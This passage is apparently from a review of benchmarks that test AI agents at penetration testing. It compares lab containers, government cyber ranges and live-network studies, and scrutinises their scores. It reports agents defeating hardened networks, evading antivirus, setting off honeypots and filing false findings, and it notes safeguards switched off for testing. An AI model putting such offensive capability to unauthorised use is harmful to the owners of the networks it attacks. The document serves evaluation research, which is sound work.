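| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without the separation or the attacker predictions | −78 | −58 |
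| Rainbow, a standard learning method | −102 | −76 |
| IQN, another standard method | −118 | −84 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | −138 | −88 |
| No action at all | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer had an advantage over the standard methods because its training in the lab included labels of the attacker's actions. The second row is a fairer comparison because that version was not trained to predict the attacker, and it still beat Rainbow and IQN, although by less. The finished defender does not need the labels, but its need for them in training limits the claim that such a defender could learn on a working network, where nobody can supply an accurate record of a real attacker's moves.

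The results also don't show transfer, because the defender was trained and tested on the same network against the same two attacker scripts. Du and Kiekintveld say they haven't shown that it can handle other attackers or a production network. They chose emulation partly because of earlier transfer results, especially a 2021 report on the simulator CybORG. Agents in that study succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator. Du and Kiekintveld don't give the success rate in the simulator, so the size of the drop is unclear.

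### Language models trained on lab hosts

A language-model agent can read a tool's output and write its own commands in a lab, as it would on a live host. This removes much of the modelling gap, because nobody has to reduce the host to a table of facts or the possible attacks to a fixed list. It doesn't remove the differences between lab hosts and live hosts.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, give the most careful account of what such training transfers. Their agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and must gain administrator access. They wrote ten generators, each of which plants one type of weakness in a container and varies details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. They also kept the test's passwords, programs and paths out of the training data. For example, one type of weakness involves ordinary programs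 with unsafe permissions, and the training containers used 24 such programs while the test used two others.

The base model was Qwen3 4B, which is small enough for a single consumer graphics card. It learned first from 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, then through reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether it had become administrator. The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each. Each run allowed 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and the commands in it.

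The base model succeeded in 40.8% of the runs. Learning from examples raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, succeeded in all 120 runs. With only five rounds, however, the small trained model succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (78.3% against 66.7%), perhaps because it had learned which weaknesses to check first.

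The 93.3% average combines success in every run of 11 scenarios with success in only two of ten runs of the twelfth. Ten of the 11 had a type of weakness the trained model had seen in training. The researchers had deliberately withheld the type in the twelfth, an escape that misuses access to Docker. The model noticed the Docker access in every failed run but couldn't use it to take control of the host. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, succeeded in all ten runs. With so few runs, the trained model's true success rate on this scenario could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, and another withheld type might have given a different result. Still, the training clearly helped the model more with new examples of familiar weaknesses than with this unfamiliar one.

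Training for longer made the model worse on new hosts. The team trained it with several different rewards and tested each resulting version on containers with values that had not appeared in training. With a reward for success alone, the score on these containers peaked at 88% and later fell to 83%, while success on the training containers stayed high. With a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the score on new containers fell from 90% to 75%. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Each score comes from 100 runs, so the eight-point difference between the final scores could be chance, but the bonus had the same effect when combined with another reward.

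The small model's score on new containers also depended on whether the larger model could see the solution while producing the examples. The small model scored 65.2% when the larger model could see the solution and 73.2% when it had to find the solution itself. Both sets of examples included the larger model's full reasoning. A larger model that knows the solution can skip the exploration and recovery from mistakes that the small model will need, so showing it the solution is similar to providing "magic" observations in simulators.

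*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used existing practice machines instead of generating new ones. It drew on more than 500 walkthroughs, mainly from Hack The Box and VulnHub, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for proposing the same commands as the human expert. The model then practised on interactive capture-the-flag tasks. On AutoPenBench, its best-of-three score rose from one task out of 33 (3.0%) to eight (24.2%). With either training stage alone, it solved only three. On Cybench, a set of 40 contest tasks, it improved from three solved tasks to six.

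Kong and colleagues provide weaker evidence of transfer than Normann does, because they report no check for overlap between the walkthroughs and the test tasks, and a public walkthrough may well cover one of the CVEs in AutoPenBench. The scores are also out of date. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), a group of agents using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 97.5% of Cybench with one attempt per task.

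Training can carry over further when the tasks share a general skill. *CVE-Factory* fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of agents working on more than 1,000 reproduced CVEs, and the model's score on a separate set of code-security tasks rose from 5.29% to 35.79%. A version trained only on flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go solved six tasks in C, up from none before training. These tasks give the agent a program's code, so the results don't show whether it would get better at finding a vulnerable service on an unfamiliar host.

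### Habits that variation does not remove

Varying a detail discourages an agent from relying on it, because doing so will sometimes reduce its reward. NASimEmu shuffles the host numbering for this reason. The structure of the neural network also matters. Janisch and colleagues compared a standard network, which learns separately about each position in the host list, with one that applies the same rules to every host. The two did about equally well on the training designs, but the second did better on new ones, although it had only 4,684 parameters and the first had 77,294.

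All of GAP's hosts have a flaw that the agent can exploit, and all of Normann's containers have a planted weakness, so neither agent can learn when to conclude that there is nothing to find. More varied hosts would not fix this if every one were still exploitable. Since many live hosts only look vulnerable, a trainer would need to add patched hosts and reward the agent for correctly reporting that it found no way in.

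One NASimEmu scenario includes a network design with no valuable hosts, so the agent's best decision is to stop as soon as it recognises the design. The agents in the experiments couldn't choose to stop, and every attempt ended after 20 steps.

The choice of variants can also create false clues. In NASimEmu's scenarios, every host with sensitive data runs the MySQL database, but only some of the other hosts do. The agent in the emulator test chose its final target partly for that reason. On a company network, the valuable data may be on a file server with no database. NASimEmu also configures each host independently, whereas computers in the same office often have the same software, and an agent could use what it learned on one to attack the next.

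More variants don't help much if they all differ in the same ways, which may be why GAP did no better with eight than with five. GLM-4 also wrote the variants without data on how common each configuration is, which the scan statistics described earlier could help to provide. To find out whether the agent had learned more than how to handle the variants, a tester would have to change something that stayed the same during training, as Normann and colleagues did with Docker. For GAP, that could mean switching off the setting that makes the Drupal flaw exploitable and counting how many more times the agent attacks the flaw before it tries something else.

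## Test networks with several hosts and defences

Most of the tests described so far end when the agent controls one machine. On a company network, an attacker who gets that far often still has to find a route to the valuable data, perhaps using a password found on the first machine.

A lone lab host also has no users. On a live network, users leave passwords and documents that an attacker can find, and their everyday activity gives defenders a baseline for spotting attacks. Most lab hosts have no filter to block suspicious requests and nobody to read the logs or disconnect a machine when something looks wrong. Adding machines, users and defences doesn't always make an attack harder, because the extra machines and users also give the attacker more ways in.

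### PACEbench and the presumption of guilt

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *PACEbench* that earlier benchmarks work under a "presumption of guilt". The experimenter points the agent at a host known to be vulnerable, so the agent never has to work out whether the host is worth attacking. This is a fair description of a Vulhub trial, but only a small share of hosts on the internet have any particular flaw.

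Their benchmark has 32 challenges, which reuse 17 CVEs from Vulhub and the Chinese practice platform iChunqiu.

| Type of challenge | Number | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 17 | One vulnerable host |
| Mixed | 7 | Several hosts that it can reach directly |
| Chained | 5 | Several hosts, some reachable only through another |
| Defended | 3 | A vulnerable website behind a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks |

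The safe hosts are fully patched copies of WordPress and Gitea, a program for hosting code. In one of the chained challenges, the team fixed a flaw that would have let the agent skip a login, so the agent has to use a password from the first host.

Seven models attempted the challenges using the team's own agent software. Each model had up to five attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The published scores are consistent with counting each flag separately, with 17 flags in the single challenges, 19 in the mixed ones and 15 in the chained ones.

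| Model | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 26% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 32% for GPT-5 mini is probably a mistake, since no whole number of flags out of 15 gives that percentage. It also conflicts with the model's overall score, which weights the single and defended challenges at 0.2 each and the mixed and chained ones at 0.3 each. The four scores in the table would give GPT-5 mini 0.244, slightly more than Claude's 0.241, but the paper lists 0.185 and ranks Claude first. The zeros for DeepSeek-R1 may be due to an unreliable connection or refusals, and the team treats that model as an outlier.

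### What made the mixed challenges harder

Every model that solved anything did worse in the mixed challenges than in the single ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that benign hosts severely weaken an agent's ability to find its targets, but their design doesn't support this. Only two of the seven mixed challenges contain benign hosts, and those two hold four of the 19 flags.

The paper's main example has the same problem. Several models could exploit CVE-2023-50564, a flaw in website software, in isolation, but none could exploit it in a mixed challenge. The paper attributes this to the benign hosts, but its list of the hosts in that challenge includes three vulnerable ones and no benign ones.

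The step limit is a more likely cause. An agent had 80 steps to exploit a single host but 150 for a mixed challenge, or 50 per flaw when there were three. Some models also ran out of room for the attack history. Qwen3-32B, for example, could read only 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once. The results therefore don't contradict the Fudan experiments, in which benign services on the same host made little difference.

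The choice of agent software mattered about as much as the extra hosts. With CAI, an older open-source agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18 percentage points lower on the single challenges. Its mixed score fell by only five points, which left hardly any difference between one host and several.

The chained challenges use almost the same flaws as the five mixed ones without benign hosts, so these two sets make a better comparison. When agents had to go through one machine to reach another, Gemini's score fell to zero, o4-mini's fell by more than half, and Claude's stayed about the same. But an agent can earn a flag on an entry host without getting any further. In one challenge, agents broke into the first server but couldn't reach the next, so Claude's four flags out of 15 are weak evidence that it could cross a network.

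No model got past any of the three firewalls. These were up-to-date versions with no publicly known weaknesses, so an agent would have needed a new way around them. The researchers don't report that a person got past them either, so the task may be impossible. The result still shows that a firewall can stop an agent that relies on known attacks. It is weak evidence about current models, because the test used small or inexpensive models from 2025.

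PACEbench also removes only part of the presumption of guilt, because every challenge still has at least one vulnerable host.

### The UK institute's first test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built larger networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two of them. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site with both office computers and control equipment.

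In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the office computers, so the test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

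AISI acknowledges that these networks differ from live ones in having no active defenders or defensive software, and that models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI planned to add monitoring, attack-detection software on individual machines, and defenders who respond in real time.

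### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, includes some of these defences. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of what Zero Energy contains. Corporate, management and research systems are in three separate Windows environments. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and protective software runs on them automatically. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no attack route planted by its builders. The models started without a username or password and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

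AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The medians are a better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra usually needs than its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines focused on that run. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

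GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably defeat this network. Its true success rate there is probably above 76%, by the same Wilson method as in Erdem's study.

In all the runs, a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. The next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Live networks have such errors too, so the result is still relevant, but it doesn't measure how well the models can break in from the internet.

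Zorz explains that AISI also turned off a Windows defence that isolates stored passwords in a small virtual machine, because it worked badly on machines that were already virtual. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The lab had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that builds up in most companies. AISI says a network without any cloud services is unusual today.

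In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and AISI believes that better agent software, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what a customer could do with the public versions.

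The models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools, instead of matching a version number with a published exploit. This behaviour, which AISI had never seen in its earlier networks, is perhaps the most important difference from a Vulhub test. It also weakens the worry that a high lab score only reflects memorised solutions, because nobody had written a solution for Zero Energy.

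### AgentCyberRange

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) intended *AgentCyberRange* as a public alternative to AISI's networks, which outsiders can't run. They are another team at Fudan University and include Mai, who led the work on TermiBench.

One benchmark has 15 web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and eight simulated company networks with 156 hosts. Only 43 of the hosts are part of an intended attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting machines, so an agent that tries everything will spend most of its effort on hosts outside those routes. Each network has three to seven sections, and only a few machines connect one section to another.

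All the hosts are containers, and one server with 32 processor cores was enough for the experiments. The design leaves out attacks on Windows domains and cloud accounts, and attempts to deceive staff. Zero Energy consists largely of Windows systems, so the two tests cover rather different skills.

Six combinations of model and agent software attacked each network three times, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. A host counted as compromised if the agent left a file on it, which in some cases had to be in a folder only an administrator can write to. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was tested with three amounts of information.

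| What GPT-5.5 knew at the start | Average success over three attempts | Success in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The entry addresses | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| The entry addresses and a map of the network | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| All of that, plus CVE numbers and other hints | 46.3% | 68.3% |

The map of which machines existed barely helped, apparently because finding the machines was less of a problem than identifying their vulnerabilities. Even with the CVE numbers, GPT-5.5 failed more often than it succeeded. Without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, excluding 12 trials in which it refused to continue, and Kimi 2.6 averaged 5.7%.

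The percentages fit a total of 41 targets, although the description of the networks lists 43 hosts on attack routes. They include partial progress, whereas AISI's success rates count only complete takeovers. GPT-5.5 compromised 31.7% of the targets here and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but the similarity between these figures is a coincidence.

Agents failed in ways that testing on a single host can't reveal. In one network, they broke into the company's wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so they never reached the code store or the application behind it. The specialised agent PentestGPT-V2 failed at the same point. Agents also wasted many steps on hosts without a usable weakness. The two-hour limit may have made this a bigger problem than it would be for a patient attacker, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 40 hours for Zero Energy.

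Agents are also harder to grade on more realistic targets. While testing the web applications, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The automatic score counts only flaws on the benchmark's list, so a person had to confirm this one separately.

### Defenders who respond

AgentCyberRange is the only one of these test networks with a defender who reacts during the attack.

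| Test | Planted route | Automatic defences | Responding defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACEbench | Yes | Web filter in three challenges | No |
| The Last Ones | Yes | None | No |
| Zero Energy | No | Protective software and strict access rules | No |
| AgentCyberRange | Yes | Antivirus and similar software on some networks | Simulated, on some networks |

The simulated defender watches for signs such as repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Some networks have honeypots. In some, the machines restart occasionally, and an agent loses its access unless it has already set up a way back in.

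Agents coped fairly well with the automatic defences. When antivirus software deleted one of their files, they often changed it and regained access. They were much worse at staying unnoticed, and repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. On a live network, defenders who saw those warnings might have stopped the attack.

Liu, Dai and colleagues don't report scores for the same network with and without its defences. The defended networks also differ from the others in layout and flaws, so a lower score on one wouldn't show that the defences were responsible. A direct test would run the same agent on two copies of a network, switch on the defender in only one, and record how many hosts the agent had compromised by the time the defender detected it.

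Some evidence suggests that models' ability to avoid detection has improved more slowly than their ability to attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Yet only GPT-6 Astra could defeat Zero Energy. Its runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so a human security team would have had nearly two days to notice it, but GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast.

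### The price of realism

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models defeated it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected it to last much longer. A test that every new model passes can no longer be used to tell which one is better. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. At that pace, models' abilities would more than double in the time it took to make Zero Energy.

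Repeating tests is also expensive. Erdem recommends at least thirty runs per model. For GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, thirty runs would cost about $13,000 and take 53 days if done one after another. Running them in parallel would save time, but each run would need its own copy of the network. Laboratories can pay for ready-made networks instead of building their own, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises these as a fully managed service. Outside researchers would then have to buy access to repeat the test.

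The secrecy around these networks is partly deliberate, because a published network could end up in models' training data and its details could help real attackers. Governments have further reasons for secrecy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing advanced models.

Others can't check results from a test network whose details are secret. A laboratory's report may list the defences, but nobody can rebuild the network without the exact software versions, security rules and router settings. Someone who rebuilt Zero Energy from its intended design would have left out the router error and produced a harder test. Without such details, the word "hardened" is also ambiguous. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but the same model succeeded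 every time against a network that Zorz calls hardened.

Liu, Dai and colleagues have published their networks, testing software and the exact versions of the agents they used, so other researchers can look for mistakes, add or remove a defender, and rerun the same attack. But future models may train on the published networks. AISI could get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by keeping its newest network private and publishing each old one, with its configuration files, once models can reliably defeat it. Models may already reliably defeat Zero Energy.

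## Tests of agents on live systems

AISI could attack Zero Energy repeatedly because nobody depended on it. Few researchers have tried attacking a working network, because doing so can interrupt people's work or expose their data. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten professional testers on the computer science network of a large research university.

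### Agents and professionals on a university network

The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Most hosts were Unix-like systems or small connected devices, with a few Windows machines. The researchers didn't add or remove any hosts. Every tester, human or AI, got a student's account, so the test didn't measure whether anyone could break in from outside without a password.

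The professionals each received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. Lin and colleagues built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

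Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. For example, a default password on a server's management console earned 8 points for severity, 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation, or 14 in all. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned none of the exploitation points and had a fifth of their value deducted.

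| Tester | Valid findings | Total score | Rank among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 15 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while exploring the network.

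ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. It would also rank second on severity points alone and third by number of valid findings. But the ranking has only one result for each version, and Erdem's repeated runs showed how much a single run can mislead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for statistical tests. They also mention in an appendix that they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the professionals had worked on this network. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS had an advantage that it wouldn't have on an unfamiliar network.

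The agents made more false reports than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, the server returned the standard code for success and ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through a web page that required no password. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. But working from the command line helped it break into an old management console that the professionals' browsers would not load because its encryption was so outdated.

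The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 figures cover only model fees, not the wages of the researcher who watched every session.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so defenders could have stopped some of these attacks. Unlike the test networks, the study had real hosts and real mistakes, but it did not have a real defence. All its models date from 2025, and no similar study of late-2026 models has turned up.

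### Open doors instead of CVEs

The findings are probably more useful than the ranking for judging lab hosts. At least seven of the nine valid findings by the better version of ARTEMIS concerned access that somebody had left open, such as default passwords, a file share that anyone could write to, and a staff directory that anyone could read. The other two concerned software weaknesses: an outdated SSH service and a flaw in the servers that look up internet names. The agent's complexity score is consistent with it exploiting the first seven and only confirming the other two, although other combinations would give the same total.

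A Vulhub entry has a single software flaw, so it tests almost the opposite skill, matching a software version with an exploit. Some of the university's hosts did have known CVEs, and one professional reported outdated versions of Grafana, several Dell management programs and two WordPress plugins. But an agent that had learned only to match versions with exploits would have missed most of what ARTEMIS found.

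### The same agents on Cybench and on the live network

Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, the set of contest tasks that Kong's team used. Readers can therefore compare three combinations of agent and model in the lab and on a live network.

| Agent and model | Cybench tasks solved | Live score | Valid live findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
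| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |

With GPT-5, the two agents were nearly equal in the lab, with percentages consistent with 18 and 17 tasks out of 37. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. Persistence explains at least part of this difference, because CyAgent reported that it was finished in just under two hours while ARTEMIS kept working. A contest task has a single flag and a clear end, so an agent gains little from being able to stay organised for ten hours.

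With CyAgent, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in the lab but lower on the live network. This reversal is much weaker evidence because the live scores differ by 4.2 points, less than many single findings were worth, and both models had four valid findings. The version of ARTEMIS that did best on the live network has no Cybench score.

In a follow-up test, the team chose four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail. It found each vulnerability at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's weakness on the live network was in recognising vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them. This is plausible, but the agent had only one attempt at each level, and the results were erratic. It found the unprotected Windows machine when told only which host to examine, but missed it when given the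 most detailed hint.

Improving an agent's lab score can make it worse on live systems. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that the security company tuned its agent to several public practice applications until it scored 99%, and that the agent's performance on real applications declined. Cobalt sells penetration testing and has an interest in dismissing benchmarks on which competitors do well. Still, Normann and colleagues measured a similar decline when they trained a small model for too long on the same containers.

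In an earlier paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested one GPT-4 agent on both isolated and live websites. On 15 vulnerabilities in the isolated sites, it succeeded in 42.7% of attempts and exploited 73.3% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. They report that it could also find vulnerabilities in live websites. This is evidence that the skill can transfer, but a comparable percentage for live sites would have to count only those with a flaw, and nobody knows in advance which ones have one.

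### From 69.3% in the lab to 1.4% per live host

The same problem affects any attempt to convert a lab score into a prediction. In Luo's experiment, the best model compromised 69.3% of the hosts with one benign service, and every one of those hosts was vulnerable. Suppose that 2% of live hosts have a flaw of the same kind. The 2% is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, since the measured share varies widely with the flaw and with which hosts are counted. Among 1,000 live hosts, 20 would be vulnerable and the agent would break into about 14:

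0.02 × 0.693 = 0.014, or 1.4% per host

This holds only if everything else is equal, which it isn't. A fuller version needs a term for the hosts without the flaw. Let v be the share of hosts with the flaw, s the agent's success rate on them, and w its success rate on all other hosts through some other weakness:

P = v × s + (1 − v) × w

The simple calculation sets w to zero and takes s from the lab. On live hosts, s could be lower because a firewall blocks the exploit, a setting disables the vulnerable feature, or someone notices the attack. It could also be higher, because some of Luo's containers lacked ordinary programs that the attacks needed and the agent couldn't search the web.

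The value of w matters more. A lab host with one CVE and up-to-date benign services has few other ways in, whereas the university's hosts had default passwords and open file shares. If the agent could get into 5% of the hosts that lack the flaw, another assumed figure, P would rise from 1.4% to 6.3%. Halving s would then lower P only to 5.6%. An agent that exploited every CVE perfectly would gain at most 2% of the hosts by doing so. A test on CVEs alone may therefore measure the smaller part of the danger.

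The value of w can't be estimated from the university study because nobody examined every host, and some of the 49 different vulnerabilities the professionals found affected many of the roughly 8,000 hosts. Ten hours divided evenly among those hosts would have been 4.5 seconds each, while Luo's agents had up to 40 minutes per attempt on a single host. On a large network, an agent's results depend heavily on which hosts it chooses to examine.

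A low rate per host doesn't make a whole company safe. If the chance of breaking into each of 100 independent hosts is 1.4%, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 75%. The true figure could be quite different, because hosts in one company often share passwords and software and so aren't independent.

Rare vulnerabilities also make false reports a bigger problem. If the agent wrongly reported 2% of the 980 hosts without the flaw, it would file about 20 false reports along with its 14 correct ones, so only 41% of its reports would be correct. This kind of mistake can't occur in a lab where every host is vulnerable.

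### Counting findings instead of flags

A live system has no flag to show that the agent is done. Irregular found in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* that agents made more false reports and exaggerated unimportant findings when they had no clear sign of success. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, therefore propose scoring every valid vulnerability an agent reports, instead of one goal the experimenter picked in advance.

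The paper's targets are three open-source applications with deliberate flaws, not live systems as its title suggests. Each run started with a fresh container in its default configuration. The agents were given the target's address and told to find and exploit everything they could. One target, a contest challenge with a single flag, turned out to have 20 vulnerabilities. An ordinary test would not have counted any finding that didn't lead to the flag.

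The scoring uses a list of 108 known flaws that security researchers compiled for the three applications. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list and marks every entry that could describe the same flaw. An algorithm then pairs as many findings with entries as possible, using each finding and each entry at most once.

For example, finding A might match flaws 1 and 2, while finding B matches only flaw 1. Pairing A with flaw 1 would leave B unpaired, so the algorithm pairs A with flaw 2 and B with flaw 1, and the agent gets credit for both. Findings that match a flaw but are left unpaired count as duplicates, and those that match nothing count as false. This method can give vague reports too much credit, since A might really have described flaw 1.

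Conde and colleagues checked the matching on 50 findings that experts had labelled. The model they chose, GPT-5.4 Mini, got about one of them wrong on average. But the 50 included no duplicates, which are probably the hardest cases. Experts also have to review unmatched findings from time to time, because an agent may discover a real flaw that isn't on the list.

The tests covered Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-source testing agents, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each. Each combination of agent and model ran three times on each target. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of known flaws that the agent finds. The precision figures below are calculated from Claude Code's published 81.2% and the published differences between the systems.

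| Agent and model | Precision | Recall compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | – |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2 points lower |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 15 points lower |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 19 points lower |

Claude Code had the best balance of precision and recall and was the cheapest and fastest, although it often reported the same flaw more than once. No agent found all the known flaws in a single run. Combining three runs nearly doubled recall for Strix with Sonnet, and most reports were still correct. For PentAGI with Sonnet, the extra runs added so many false reports that precision fell markedly. A best-of-three score would not have shown this difference, because it does not count false reports.

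These precision figures would probably be lower on live websites. An application with 60 known flaws, like the largest of the three, gives an agent many chances to be right. The applications and their flaws are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Strix ran for almost 12 hours and missed a then-unpublished flaw in the network-management program phpIPAM. One miss is little evidence about Strix in general, but a list of published flaws can't test whether an agent finds unpublished ones.

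Five of the six researchers work for Ethiack, which sells an automated testing system called Hackian. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde, 2026) describes a penetration-testing agent as a core part of that product. The company benefits if customers stop trusting flag-based scores, but its own agent isn't in the published comparison. The team also released its code and list of flaws, so others can check the scoring.

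### Authorised bug bounty results

Bug bounty programmes provide much larger samples of live systems. In these programmes, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and usually pays for valid ones. HackerOne, the largest bug bounty platform, began admitting autonomous agents under special rules in February 2025.

The company XBOW tested its agent on contest challenges and open-source software before moving it to HackerOne, where it reached first place on the US leaderboard in 2025. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of most of the agent's nearly 1,060 reports. Organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates of earlier ones, 209 as informative (possibly correct, but not needing a fix) and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were new or awaiting review.

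Organisations accepted 49% of the reports they had decided on. The figure rises to 72% if duplicates count as correct, since somebody else had already reported the same flaw. Neither figure fits XBOW's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission, as HackerOne's rules required, so the agent's unfiltered output may have been less accurate.

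Figures for the whole platform are similar. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents, nearly half of them valid. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) puts the number of valid reports at 560, or 49%. These figures may not independently confirm XBOW's, because XBOW could have submitted most of the reports if the two counts cover the same period.

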